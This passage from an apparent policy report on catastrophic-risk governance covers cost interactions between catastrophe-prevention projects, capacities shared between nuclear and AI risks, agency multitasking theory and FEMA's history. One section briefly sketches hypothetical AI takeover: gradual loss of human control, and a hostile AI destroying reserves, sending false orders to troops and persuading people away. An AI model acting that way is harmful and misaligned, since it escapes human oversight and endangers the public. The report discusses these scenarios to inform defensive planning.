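At this level of risk aversion, a score of 1.2 means the policy is worth as much as a permanent 20% rise in consumption. Averting both catastrophes is better than doing nothing but worse than averting only one. Once the society has paid to end pandemics, ending nuclear war is worth at most a third of what people have left, but it costs 40%.

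A government could be worse off carrying out both a pandemic project and a nuclear project than carrying out only one, even if each agency has correctly found that its own project passes a cost-benefit test.

Ranking the dangers and working down the list doesn't solve the problem either. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, averting one large catastrophe would cost a third of consumption and is worth half of it. Averting each of two smaller ones would cost a fifth and is worth three-eighths. Averting the large one is the best single project, scoring 1.33. But averting all three scores 1.37 and averting only the two smaller ones scores 1.41, so an official who began with the large one would miss the best combination.

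Governments can rarely eliminate a danger, but the method also works for policies that only make it less likely. In the pandemic example, halving the frequency of pandemics would be worth a third of consumption, more than half the value of ending them.

### How much the result matters in practice

The result holds only if risk aversion is above 1. If it is exactly 1, officials can correctly judge each project on its own. Estimates from studies of finance and the wider economy are typically between 2 and 5, so this assumption is fairly safe. Martin and Pindyck also assume that each cost permanently lowers the level of consumption. If costs and benefits changed its growth rate instead, officials could judge each project separately.

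The size of the projects matters more. Suppose ending pandemics and ending nuclear war each cost 1% of consumption instead of 40%. Averting one would then score 1.98 and averting both 2.94, so the society should do both. Most preparedness programs cost far less than 1% of national consumption, so the interaction between costs would rarely be a good reason to cancel one. The interaction could matter for a decision to halt the development of advanced AI or to build shelters for an entire population.

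But many small projects can add up to a large one. Martin and Pindyck consider a long list of identical dangers, where averting each one costs 1.5% of consumption and is worth 2%. The society should avert only 17 of them if its risk aversion is 2, and only six if it is 4.

They also applied the method to seven real dangers: a "mega-virus," climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. Averting any one of them passes a cost-benefit test, and averting all seven would cost about 16% of consumption. At a risk aversion of 2, the best choice is to avert everything except climate catastrophe and earthquakes. At 4, it is best to avert climate catastrophe too, but no longer bioterrorism or storms. This is because climate catastrophe is rarer but more damaging than either, and people who are more averse to risk care more about the worst outcomes.

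Martin and Pindyck call these estimates speculative, and the list includes neither nuclear war nor AI. By their figures, at a risk aversion of 2, choosing the best five projects instead of all seven is worth slightly less than 1% of consumption. That is a lot of money for a large country, but much smaller than the likely errors in the estimates.

The method also suits some catastrophes better than others. The 2015 paper converts deaths into lost consumption, treating the death of 1% of the population as at least as bad as a 5% fall in consumption. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, later added lost lives to the analysis directly. Extinction is harder to include. When risk aversion is above 1, a fall to zero consumption counts as an infinite loss, so any chance of extinction would outweigh every other consideration.

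A government would also need to know what it costs to reduce each risk. The UK register scores likelihood and impact but doesn't estimate this cost, and the reporting duties in the 2022 Act don't clearly require an estimate. Without one, officials can use a joint assessment to identify which risks to worry about, but not to choose which combination of projects to fund.

### Dangers that make each other worse

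Catastrophes are often linked, although Martin and Pindyck assume that they strike independently. These links may be a better everyday reason to assess catastrophes together, because they matter even when the policies are cheap.

In November 2026, the journal *One Earth* published a horizon scan of global catastrophic risks. A horizon scan is an organized search for problems that could become serious but have received little attention. Giuseppe Dal Prá of the Odyssean Institute and the Cambridge conservation scientist William Sutherland led the work, which had 30 authors on four continents. According to Cremades (2026), one of the authors, they looked for emerging or neglected contributors to events that could kill a quarter of humanity or severely disrupt systems such as food, energy or governance. Experts scored the issues, and the authors ranked the top 15 and mapped the categories that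 connect them. In Sutherland's earlier conservation scans, participants scored issues privately, discussed them and then scored them again, and this scan probably worked similarly.

Of the 15 issues, the use of AI in nuclear weapons systems came first. Weak state capacity (a government's limited ability to carry out its decisions) came second, ahead of cascading failures in the global food system. Five of the issues center on AI and six on climate change.

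These ranks aren't estimates of probability. The authors were looking for neglected problems, so a well-known danger could rank low or not appear at all. They did the scan in 2024, and Cremades notes that several of the issues have since become headline news. The literature review *What could go wrong?* points out that groups of researchers sometimes focus on quite different kinds of events, so a different panel might have chosen other issues. But the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global catastrophic risks 2026* (2026) also includes AI in military decision-making among its five risks, along with weapons of mass destruction.

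Separate agencies could miss the danger from AI in nuclear weapons systems. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year, and using AI in early-warning systems would raise it to 1.3%. A nuclear agency that studied only the older systems would report 1%, and an AI agency that left war to the nuclear experts would not report any risk of war. Over 30 years, the extra risk would raise the chance of war from about 26% to about 32%, but neither agency's report would include it. If both agencies instead counted the extra risk, a government that added their figures together would count it twice.

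According to Cremades, weak state institutions make every other risk worse. Suppose better-run ministries would reduce each of six equally large risks by 5%. An agency responsible for one of those risks would see only a small benefit and might reasonably spend its money on something else. An office that assessed all six could see the total reduction, which would equal 30% of one of the risks.

Cremades concludes that when governments tackle threats one at a time, the same underlying causes keep producing new ones. The scan suggests that experts see many connections between risks. It doesn't measure how strong those connections are, so it can't show how much safer a country would be if it addressed those causes first.

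### Common causes and common tasks

Sepasspour makes a similar argument for all-hazards policy, tracing nuclear weapons, climate change, pandemics, advanced technologies and space weather to common drivers such as geopolitical competition, economic growth and technological advancement. Governments also face similar challenges in dealing with these threats.

A government might reduce two dangers at once by acting on a cause they share. Even if their causes differ, it can use the same people and equipment for both when they require similar work, such as moving supplies or warning the public.

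Acting on the common causes is difficult. No agency can run a program to end geopolitical competition, and most governments want more economic growth. Governments have also been working for decades, for other reasons, on the weak global governance and slow human development that Willis and colleagues listed. Some narrower causes are more manageable. For example, if rival governments trusted each other more, they might be less likely to start a nuclear war or rush out an unsafe AI system to stay ahead.

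The practical case for all-hazards policy therefore rests mostly on the common tasks. Martin and Pindyck's model shows why these could be valuable. In the earlier example, ending pandemics and ending nuclear war each cost 40% of consumption, and doing both was a mistake. A single measure that did both for 40% would score 1.8, compared with 1.2 for averting only one, and would remain the better choice at any cost below 60%.

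Few measures are highly effective against two very different dangers. But a stockpile that helps in several disasters is more likely to be needed than one that helps in a single disaster. If a country faces three independent disasters, each with a 5% chance of happening over 30 years, a stockpile that helps in all three has about a 14% chance of being needed in that time, compared with 5% for a stockpile that helps in only one.

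### Prevention, response and resilience

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) sorts protections against extinction into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from growing to a global scale, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. Emergency managers use "response" more broadly, to include relief work after a disaster, but here it means containing the danger.

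Humanity goes extinct only if all three layers fail. Suppose a nuclear war has a 10% chance of starting, a 20% chance of becoming a global catastrophe if it starts, and a 5% chance of causing extinction if it becomes a global catastrophe. The chance of extinction is then 10% × 20% × 5%, or 0.1%. Halving any one of the three figures would halve the chance of extinction. A country that has worked hard on prevention may therefore find cheaper improvements in the other layers.

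Under the same framework, a layer shared across several risks could reduce the total more than one that addresses a single risk. Imagine three risks that each have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction, for a total of about 0.3%. If a specialist body halves the chance that one of them starts, the total falls to 0.25%. If better food reserves halve the chance that humanity dies out after any of the three starts, the total falls to 0.15%. This larger reduction requires the reserves to help in all three cases, which is doubtful for AI.

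In a global catastrophe short of extinction, resilience can greatly reduce the number of people who die, though it can't change the chance that the catastrophe happens.

### Which capacities help against both nuclear war and AI?

The table sorts six kinds of capacity by their use against nuclear war and an AI catastrophe. The last column is a rough judgment.

| Capacity | Nuclear war | AI catastrophe | What both can share |
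|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity of government | Successors for leaders, dispersed and protected sites | Reliable ways to verify orders, offices that can work without compromised computers | Most legal arrangements, some equipment |
| Crisis communications | Hotlines between rivals, public warnings | The same, with protection against faked messages | Most of it |
| Emergency supply | Food, fuel and medicine, possibly for years | Food, fuel and medicine while networks are down | Most of it, but the amounts differ |
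| Attribution | Missile tracking, analysis of radioactive debris | Computer logs, analysis of code and AI models | Intelligence staff and the final judgment |
| Arms control | Limits on warheads and missiles | Limits on computing power or on uses of AI | Diplomats, and agreements on AI in nuclear forces |
| Model testing | Useful only where AI affects nuclear risk | Central to prevention | Very little |

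Plans for continuity of government can mostly be shared between missile attacks and AI takeovers, because either could leave a country unsure who is in charge. Rules about who succeeds a dead or missing leader work whatever the cause. The equipment is less interchangeable. A bunker protects officials from a missile, but not from an AI system that has taken over the networked computers they use to run the country. Paper records and simple radios would help in both cases.

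Hotlines between governments may be the most versatile item on the list. Leaders can use one during a nuclear crisis to explain that a missile launch was a test or an accident. They could use the same line to explain that an AI system attacking a rival's power grid was not acting on their orders. In either case, a believable message could prevent retaliation. Because AI can imitate a leader's voice, both sides would need a secure way to confirm who is speaking.

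The same emergency supplies can serve for different catastrophes, up to a point. A month of food would carry a city through a long blackout, but after a nuclear winter it would run out long before farmers could harvest a normal crop. Labelling a blackout reserve "all-hazards" therefore doesn't prepare a government for both.

Attribution, or working out who caused an attack, initially requires different experts for different kinds of attack. A physicist who can identify the source of nuclear material has no special ability to trace an AI agent through a computer network. But in both cases, someone later has to weigh the evidence and tell the president or prime minister how confident to be. An experienced team could do that for both kinds of attack, and the same standards of evidence would help in both.

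Arms control is mostly specific to each technology. Inspectors can count missiles, but anyone with a copy of an AI model can make more copies. But some agreements cover both nuclear weapons and AI. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Negotiators need to understand both nuclear command and AI to turn a statement like that into a commitment either country can verify.

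Testing AI models before release does almost nothing to prevent a war that starts over a border dispute. It can reduce nuclear risk in special cases, such as by revealing that a model gives useful advice on building a weapon or that a warning system misreads harmless data. Testers would need nuclear specialists to help design and interpret these tests.

### Why sharing is easier after a disaster

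Many catastrophes leave people short of the same things, even when their causes are very different. Preventing a nuclear disaster has little in common with preventing an AI disaster, but relief workers can often do the same job after either.

A review by the New Zealand company Adapt Research supports handling catastrophic risks together. According to El-Balad's *Adapt Research Ltd Maps Global Catastrophic Risk Gaps in 152 Papers* (2026), the reviewers screened 3,200 candidate papers and organized the evidence around three pathways to harm instead of a list of hazards. A nuclear winter and a very large volcanic eruption both reduce crop yields. A cyberattack, a severe solar storm and the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth can all shut down the power grid. Boyd and Wilson similarly call for general resilience that meets people's basic needs in many kinds of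 global disaster. Boyd founded Adapt Research, so their view isn't fully independent of the review.

Preventing a nuclear war and preventing an AI catastrophe also involve different people and require mostly different powers and skills. To prevent a nuclear war, a government has to influence a handful of other governments and its own military, while to prevent an AI catastrophe, it may have to regulate companies that change their products every few months.

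Some prevention, however, works against more than one risk. Protecting nuclear command systems from hackers helps whether the hacker is a person or an AI system. Martin and Pindyck suggest that a policy against nuclear terrorism may also prevent bioterrorism. They mention rigorous inspection of shipping containers as one way to make a catastrophe less likely, and such inspections could look for more than one kind of weapon. Hotlines and agreements to keep AI out of launch decisions are also shared prevention, since both could stop a nuclear war from starting.

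Some measures that help in one disaster could do harm in another. Survivors of a nuclear attack may need shelter from fallout, but crowding people into shelters during a pandemic could spread the disease. Border closures can create a similar conflict, because an island that relied on isolation in a pandemic might urgently need ships to keep arriving after a nuclear war. In the Adapt Research review, places that tried to keep COVID-19 out or eliminate it had 2.1 fewer deaths per 100,000 people than expected, while other places had 166.5 more. Border closures may not explain the whole difference, since many of the successful places may have had other advantages, such as being islands or having capable governments.

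The Adapt Research reviewers declined to combine such factors into a single resilience score, partly because the factors' benefits don't necessarily add together. This is a good reason to be suspicious of any measure a government describes as useful against everything.

Governments can share capacity across catastrophic risks wherever those risks overlap. Most of the overlap comes after a disaster, when different causes produce the same shortages. Some comes earlier, and the connection between AI and nuclear weapons is probably the most important example. Containment can usually be shared only in part. A ceasefire, a quarantine and the shutdown of a rogue AI system require different experts, but one command center could coordinate any of them.

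### AI catastrophes that emergency planners can't fix

Shared capacity depends on having a disaster to respond to and people who are free to respond. Some AI catastrophes might not provide either.

People could lose control gradually if companies and governments handed more and more decisions to AI systems. There might never be a day when an official could declare an emergency. Electricity and food would still be available, so food reserves would be irrelevant. Continuity plans might not help either, because the government would appear to be working normally even if no one in it could change what the AI systems were doing.

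Unlike a volcano, a hostile and highly capable AI system could also work against the responders. It might destroy stored grain, send false orders to the troops guarding it, or persuade people to stay away. Widely known plans could help it choose targets. Backup systems would still have some value, especially simple ones disconnected from networks, but planners couldn't assume that a method would keep working just because it had worked the day before.

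In the most extreme scenarios, an AI system could kill everyone or leave survivors permanently unable to regain control, so only prevention or very early containment would help.

Researchers disagree about how much attention these scenarios deserve. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that different views of catastrophic AI risk lead to different advice. Some researchers recommended making the whole subject a research priority, based on their model of how a superintelligent system could cause a catastrophe, while others would put resources into the risks of peripheral systems first.

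The value of shared capacity against AI therefore depends on how an AI catastrophe is likely to unfold. Suppose that better reserves, communications and backup systems would halve the deaths from AI-assisted pandemics, cyberattacks and wars, but prevent none if AI systems take control. If those three dangers account for 80% of the expected deaths from AI, the shared measures would prevent 40% of the total. If they account for only 20%, the measures would prevent 10%, and most of the work would fall to the people who test, regulate and contain AI systems.

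## Why might a broad mandate spread attention too thin?

Shared capacity only helps if the agency with the broad mandate builds it. Voters and legislators can judge an agency's work on floods every year, but they may never see its plans for nuclear war used. Its managers therefore have good reason to put most of their staff on floods. Economists and legal scholars predict that agencies with several goals will neglect hard-to-measure goals that take staff away from the others. The prediction is weaker when work on one goal also helps with another.

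### Effort follows visible results

The standard model comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991). An employer hires someone to do several tasks and can't observe the effort that goes into each, but can tie pay to imperfect measures of the results. A bonus for one task makes the worker try harder at it, but if the tasks compete for time, the worker also spends less time on the others.

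Suppose a teacher divides time between basic skills, which tests can measure, and higher-order thinking, which they can't. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus on test scores is a fraction, and its top line is:

B1 − B2 × (C12 / C22)

B1 is the value of slightly more effort on basic skills, and B2 is the value of slightly more effort on thinking. C12 measures how much extra effort on one makes extra effort on the other harder for the teacher, and C22 measures how quickly teaching thinking gets harder as the teacher does more of it. The denominator makes the bonus smaller when scores are noisy and the teacher dislikes risk.

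If B1 and B2 are both 1 and the teacher cares only about total hours worked, C12 / C22 is also 1. The best bonus is then zero, so the school should pay a fixed salary. But if teaching basic skills made it easier to teach thinking, the ratio might be −0.5, and the top line would rise to 1.5.

A fixed salary works in this model because people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks. Neglect is therefore avoidable if rewards don't depend heavily on visible results, but a legislature may find it hard to stop rewarding such results when voters can see whether their town flooded.

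An invented example shows how large the effect could be. An agency has 104 staff to divide between yearly floods and a rare catastrophe that matters just as much. Its protection against each danger is the square root of the number of people working on it, so each extra person adds less than the one before. Congress sees all of the agency's success against floods but only a fifth of its success against the catastrophe. The agency tries to maximize what Congress sees:

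√(flood staff) + 1/5 × √(catastrophe staff)

This is highest when flood staff outnumber catastrophe staff by 25 to 1 (25 is the square of 5), so the agency assigns 100 people to floods and 4 to the catastrophe.

| Staff on floods and catastrophe | Flood protection | Catastrophe protection | Total protection | Success Congress sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 and 52 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 14.4 | 8.7 |
| 100 and 4 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 10.4 |

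The managers could believe that both dangers matter equally and still choose 100 and 4, because an equal split would make the agency look worse.

The result changes if flood work also helps against the catastrophe. Suppose every four people working on floods also do the work of one catastrophe specialist. The agency would then assign all 104 people to floods, but they would protect against the catastrophe as well as 26 specialists could, for a score of 5.1. Total protection would be 15.3, close to the best possible 15.6. However, nobody would be working on the things a real catastrophe would require that flood work never provides, such as radiation monitors.

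### Neglect of secondary duties

The legal scholar Eric Biber applied this theory to government in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009). He argues that the goals agencies are most likely to neglect are those that are hard to measure and interfere with their main work. He says this can happen even if an agency shares Congress's goals and no industry has captured it. Congress can't pay agencies bonuses, but it can change their budgets or call their leaders to unpleasant hearings.

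Biber's main case is the US Forest Service. Congress explicitly added recreation and wildlife to its goals in 1960, and in 1976 required it to maintain a diversity of plants and animals. But the service kept increasing timber production through the late 1970s and 1980s. It was also slow to collect information about the spotted owl, which lived in the old forests that loggers were cutting. Owls are harder to count than timber because they are hard to find, and people disagree about what makes a landscape beautiful.

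The case is an imperfect test because members of Congress who controlled the service's budget often wanted more timber, and part of that budget came from timber sales. So the service may have been following its strongest instructions. Its priorities also shifted in the late 1980s and 1990s, partly because it had hired people from a wider range of professions.

An agency could try to solve the problem by measuring its neglected goals better. Biber thinks many agencies won't, because they attract and motivate staff with one central mission and find it hard to change. A more basic difficulty is that rare catastrophes provide little evidence of how well an agency prepares for them. If 30 years pass without a nuclear war, nobody can tell from that alone whether the civil defense office was any good.

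### Unclear priorities

A long list of duties can also leave staff unsure which matter most. A planner told to prepare for every hazard may not know whether to work on hurricane shelters or fallout shelters first. Researchers call this goal ambiguity. Many writers had assumed that it strongly affects public agencies, but few had measured it. Chun and Rainey (2005) tested this assumption in *Goal ambiguity and organizational performance in US Federal agencies*, building on their earlier measures of four dimensions of ambiguity.

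*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, a later paper, supports part of the concern. It studies agencies whose programs require staff to both support and restrain the same people or companies. Staff at these agencies are generally less certain how their work connects to the agency's goals, which helps explain why the agencies are less likely to meet those goals. Disaster agencies have this conflict in only some of their work, such as when they both help and regulate people who build on floodplains, so the finding may apply to them only weakly.

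Splitting up an agency can also cause problems. After the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, US policymakers reorganized the agencies involved to give each a sharper focus. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) uses a formal model to examine that reasoning. In the model, unclear priorities do harm performance, but one agency can still do better than two if the tasks needed to meet its goals require close coordination. In an evacuation, for example, the people who issue the warning and the people who run the buses have to agree on when to start.

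### What happens when agencies merge

When Congress created DHS, it combined 22 agencies, including FEMA and the Coast Guard. Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006), in *Crisis Bureaucracy*, argue that President George W. Bush gave the merged agencies new security duties without additional budgets, which forced them to take resources from their older work. They think this was partly deliberate, because a huge department also served domestic policy aims unrelated to security. They also argue that the merger hurt homeland security itself.

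*Running Aground* (Cuéllar, 2007) describes the best-documented case, the Coast Guard. After the September 11 attacks, its vessels and aircraft spent a third fewer hours protecting marine life than before, 43% fewer on marine safety, and 64% fewer on environmental protection. Annual spending on environmental protection fell from more than $250 million in 2001 to less than $150 million in 2005.

But the hours fell before the Coast Guard had finished moving to DHS. The new counterterrorism work probably caused most of the drop, and the merger could at most have prolonged it. The Coast Guard later reported slight increases in hours for its non-security missions, though Cuéllar notes that it gave figures for only a few of them. There is therefore stronger evidence that new duties crowd out old ones when resources don't keep up than that merging agencies crowds them out by itself.

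At the Coast Guard, unlike in the flood example, a rare and dramatic danger displaced routine work, because political leaders were watching terrorism most closely after the attacks. A broad agency may therefore neglect a catastrophe for decades and then, once one happens, neglect almost everything else, including the next catastrophe.

Priorities can still shift quickly. Maritime migration from Haiti and Cuba rose sharply after 2021. From August 2022 to September 2024, the Coast Guard sent 80 cutters to its Caribbean migrant operation, 38 of them reassigned from other missions, according to Military Times' *Coast Guard hurt drug interdiction by focusing on migrants, GAO says* (2026). GAO's *Coast Guard* (2026) concluded that the shift reduced the service's ability to do other work, such as stopping drug smugglers. However, the Coast Guard had missed its main drug target every year since fiscal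 2015, so the migrant operation can't be the only cause of the missed targets.

### What a narrow agency risks

The multitask model assumes a fixed number of staff, but a legislature can cut an agency that seems to have nothing to do. An office that works only on supervolcanoes might never have an eruption to justify its budget. The parts of American civil defense that were useful only in a nuclear war fared badly for a similar reason. A broad agency has a disaster to respond to almost every year, which helps protect its budget.

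In the invented example, Congress could split the agency into a flood agency and a catastrophe agency with 52 people each. If Congress later cut the catastrophe agency's staff, that agency would still protect against the catastrophe better than the broad agency did as long as it kept at least five people. But it would need to keep at least 23 for the two agencies together to provide more total protection than the broad agency did, assuming the people it lost did not move to the flood agency. The case for a separate agency therefore depends a good deal on whether its funding would last through years without a catastrophe.

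A broad agency also gives its staff regular practice. During Hurricane Katrina, the Coast Guard rescued nearly half of the 75,000 people stranded in New Orleans, according to a news report that Cuéllar cites. Its crews already did rescues in their ordinary work, though such practice helps only with similar tasks.

The ability to reassign ships is also an advantage. Many of the migrants were crossing in overloaded or unseaworthy boats, and Coast Guard officials called intercepting them a life-saving mission. If the cutters had belonged to an agency that only fought drug smuggling, moving them would have required an agreement between agencies. Whether reassigning them looks like neglect depends partly on which emergency one cares about.

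A broad agency may also notice risks that nobody is responsible for, such as the use of AI in nuclear early-warning systems. This is a good reason to have someone assess all the risks together, but a small office could do that without absorbing the agencies that respond to them.

### Should responsibilities overlap?

Governments often consider it wasteful for two bodies to do the same work. The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that duplication can make a system more reliable. He described an airliner that landed safely with a faulty rudder because the pilot could compensate with other features of the plane. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), Landau also warned that an organization with only the minimum number of parts could not detect its own errors.

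If two agencies each have a 20% chance of missing the signs of a coming catastrophe, and they fail independently, both will miss the signs only 4% of the time. But agencies that rely on the same satellite or the same group of experts will often fail together. If each agency's overall chance is still 20%, but a shared flaw makes both miss the signs 10% of the time and their other failures are independent, both will miss them about 11% of the time.

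A second agency can also make things worse by encouraging the first to relax. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models agencies that choose how hard to work and may disagree with the politicians who oversee them. Earlier studies had treated agencies' behavior as fixed, and so left out the possibility that each would rely on the other. If both agencies in the example relaxed until each missed half the signs, together they would miss 25%, which is more than a single careful agency would miss.

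In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer should never make two people jointly responsible for the same small task, because both would then bear the risk of an inaccurate performance measure. This seems to contradict Landau, but the model concerns motivation, while Landau was concerned with catching mistakes. A government can address both by making one body responsible for a job and assigning another to check it.

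Biber describes two ways for one agency to check another's decisions. The checking agency can comment publicly on them or have the power to block them, as the US Fish and Wildlife Service can when a federal project threatens an endangered species. A veto is harder to ignore, but it can cause delays and lawsuits.

### When each effect should dominate

A broad mandate should build capacity for catastrophes when everyday work closely resembles the work needed in one. When the two differ, capacity depends more on whether the government protects the budget for work on rare dangers, reports on that work separately and tests it where outsiders can see.

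An imperfect protected budget can still help. In the invented example without any overlap, requiring at least 30 of the 104 staff to work on the catastrophe would raise total protection from 12 to 14.1, close to the maximum of 14.4. Protecting a mission only in words is weaker. The U.S. Code bars the Secretary of Homeland Security from significantly reducing the Coast Guard's missions unless a later law allows it or a temporary waiver applies, but the migrant operation still drew ships away from other work.

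Reporting on each mission separately makes such shifts easier to detect. The DHS inspector general's *Annual Review of the United States Coast Guard's Mission Performance (FY 2011)* (2012) examined the hours spent on individual missions. Hours measure effort rather than success, and measures of success can mislead. Cuéllar points out that the Coast Guard judged its protection of marine life by the share of boarded fishing vessels that were obeying the rules. It could board fewer vessels and still appear to be doing well.

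An exercise gives an agency a result to show before any catastrophe happens. If exercises made success against the catastrophe half as visible as success against floods, rather than a fifth as visible, the agency in the example would assign about 21 people to the catastrophe instead of 4. But people can game a test. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving students answers to a statewide exam to improve her own performance rating. An agency that wrote its own scenario could prepare for that scenario and little else, so outsiders should choose the scenario and publish as much of the result as security allows.

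The 2022 Act provides little of this protection. It has no dedicated funding, requires only infrequent reports and sets no firm date for its exercise. The theory therefore predicts that agencies working under the Act will do best at preparations they also need for hurricanes, such as emergency communications. Work with no everyday use, such as planning to feed the country through several failed harvests, is the most likely to get a share as small as four people out of 104.

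## What happened when one agency held many hazards?

FEMA has been responsible for handling almost every kind of disaster in the United States since 1979. It responded badly to Hurricane Andrew in 1992, when much of its staff still worked on planning for nuclear war, and it rebuilt its reputation by concentrating on natural disasters. Its skill at coordinating other agencies has since been useful in emergencies as different as Ebola and a chemical spill. In the United Kingdom, the government prepared for the wrong pandemic despite having a widely admired assessment of many risks.

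### One agency, several cultures

President Carter's merger took effect on April 1, 1979. *Reputation and Federal Emergency Preparedness Agencies, 1948-2003* (Roberts 2004), a history based on archives and interviews, reports that the merger combined the Pentagon's civil defense agency with more than 100 federal disaster programs that answered to 20 congressional committees. To satisfy those committees and interest groups, the plan moved each program into FEMA with its political appointees. One participant compared the result to making a cake with the milk still in the bottle and the eggs still in the carton.

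The staff had little in common. The civil defense people came from the Pentagon and tended to have seniority. The disaster relief people had felt so close to the president that they used to answer the phone "White House." Others came from programs for firefighters. John Macy, the first director, tried to unite them around the similarities between natural disasters and war, and began work on warning and command systems that would serve for both.

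Ronald Reagan became president in 1981 and had other priorities. His first FEMA director, Louis Giuffrida, had run a counterterrorism training center in California. Giuffrida asked FEMA's lawyers whether he could rename the agency the Office of Civil Defense, but he couldn't because its name was in the law. FEMA also proposed a seven-year, $4.2 billion civil defense program, but support in Congress soon weakened. Giuffrida's deputy wrote a secret contingency plan that included martial law. In 1984 the attorney general objected that FEMA was exceeding its proper role as a coordinating agency. Giuffrida resigned the next year, after a federal investigation into alleged fraud and mismanagement.

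Much of FEMA's work on nuclear war was secret, so it is hard to say how much of the agency's effort went to it. The National Academy of Public Administration, which Congress commissioned to study the agency, reported in 1993 that national security emergencies took up about 38% of its staff and 27% of its budget, or about $100 million, excluding the disaster relief fund. Journalists gave higher figures. *Disaster Agency Focused Mainly on Nuclear War* (Lipman and Jaspin, 1993) reported that FEMA had spent most of its time and money over the previous decade on a $1.3 billion program to keep the government running during a nuclear war. Only 20 members of Congress were cleared to know about it. *FEMA, the man-made disaster*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, also put the share at more than half of the budget.

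The dollar figures are closer together than the percentages. Spread over ten years, $1.3 billion is $130 million a year, not much more than NAPA's $100 million. The percentages may therefore differ mainly because the sources used different figures for the rest of FEMA's budget. Even the lowest estimate is a large share of the budget for one hazard.

Models of how agencies divide their effort depend on what overseers reward, so they don't necessarily predict that an agency will favor frequent, visible hazards such as hurricanes over nuclear war. In the early 1980s the White House cared a great deal about nuclear war, and secrecy kept most of Congress from seeing what FEMA was giving up to prepare for it.

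### Hurricane Andrew

Hurricane Andrew struck South Florida in August 1992. GAO's *Disaster Management* (1993) put the economic loss at about $30 billion, then the largest from any natural disaster in US history. The storm destroyed or seriously damaged at least 75,000 homes and left more than 160,000 people homeless.

FEMA had sent communications equipment to the area before the storm arrived. But the police, firefighters, emergency managers and power companies who were supposed to respond were victims themselves, so nobody could survey the damage. State officials kept asking what the county needed, and local officials answered, "Send Everything!" Three days after the storm, the county's emergency director, Kate Hale, asked at a press conference, "Where the hell is the cavalry on this one?" President George H. W. Bush eventually sent nearly 20,000 troops and put the secretary of transportation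 in charge instead of FEMA's director.

FEMA had finished an all-hazards plan, the Federal Response Plan, four months before Hurricane Andrew. The plan was an agreement among 26 federal agencies and the Red Cross, and Andrew was the first disaster in which FEMA used it fully. GAO found that the plan did not provide for a comprehensive assessment of damage and victims' needs, which South Florida lacked.

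GAO also found that two of FEMA's main divisions worked in isolation from each other. The National Preparedness Directorate, which handled national security emergencies, had planners, vehicles, communications gear and computer models, and could send them anywhere in the country quickly. Another directorate responded to ordinary disasters. NAPA charged in its study that the national security staff had been unwilling to use their equipment after hurricanes and floods because they feared exposing it to an enemy. In July 1992, a month before Hurricane Andrew, FEMA's general counsel had advised that the civil defense law did not authorize a federal response to a natural catastrophe.

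FEMA's grants to the states had a similar problem. FEMA gave states about $100 million a year for civil defense, and since 1981 the law had required it to let them spend the money in ways that also helped with natural disasters. But many state and local officials told GAO that nuclear concerns still dominated FEMA's review of their applications.

William Cumming, a lawyer who worked at FEMA from its founding until 1999, rejected part of this account. He told Roberts that the agency had let disaster responders use its national security equipment since 1984, and that the secretive nuclear staff made an easy scapegoat. In his view, FEMA had too few people and too little money to do both jobs.

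Both explanations could be right. If an agency is too small for its duties and assigns 38% of its staff to one of them, it will do the others poorly. But GAO called the problems "more systemic than agency-specific," and some had little to do with nuclear war. Federal agencies hesitated to prepare before the president had declared a disaster, because FEMA might never pay them back. Nobody had corrected the weaknesses that earlier exercises revealed, and they reappeared during Andrew.

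FEMA's response to Hurricane Andrew is good evidence that one hazard can crowd out others inside a broad agency, but weaker evidence against giving one agency many hazards. FEMA had the equipment to respond faster, but kept it in a separate division, under separate rules, for a different kind of disaster.

As a remedy, GAO proposed keeping FEMA's broad remit but creating a unit inside the agency devoted to catastrophic disasters of many kinds, with permanent liaisons from other departments. Between disasters, the unit would predict the effects of possible catastrophes and plan for them. GAO also wanted a senior White House official to oversee the work, but not full-time, because a full-time overseer would duplicate the job of FEMA's director.

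### The all-hazards recovery

James Lee Witt, who had run emergency services in Arkansas, became FEMA's director in 1993. A congressman had introduced a bill to abolish the agency, and Witt asked him for a year to fix it. Witt reorganized FEMA along the lines that NAPA had recommended and made "all hazards" its central idea. According to a Columbia University case study, he cut red tape and moved resources from preparing for nuclear attack to other disasters, and the agency was already more nimble when floods struck the Midwest that summer. In 1994 Congress repealed the old civil defense law, and in 1996 President Bill Clinton gave Witt a seat in the Cabinet.

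Roberts measured the change by counting favorable and unfavorable newspaper editorials about FEMA. By the end of the decade, it had gone from a national joke to one of the most respected agencies in Washington. But editorials only measure reputation, and Roberts adds that Witt had more federal money to hand out and was lucky that no catastrophic disaster struck in his eight years.

By FEMA's count, presidents declared 460 major disasters in the 1990s, nearly double the number in the 1980s. The agency spent more than $25.4 billion on declared disasters and emergencies, compared with $3.9 billion in the decade before. Some of the increase came before Witt, and some reflects worse weather. Still, an agency that can send help more readily will usually be more popular, however it is organized.

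Roberts found that although FEMA's approach was called "all hazards," natural disasters became its main focus in these years. Officials could use the same warning, evacuation and damage assessment skills in many emergencies, whereas terrorism and nuclear accidents were rare and needed specialized preparation. People who worked on counterterrorism and civil defense complained that Witt had pushed their concerns aside.

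FEMA's record in the 1990s therefore supports giving an agency a clear mission at least as much as it supports giving it a broad one. FEMA handled the disasters that happened every year well, as the theory of agency behavior predicts. It never had to respond to a nuclear attack, and it had probably become less ready for one.

### Homeland security and Katrina

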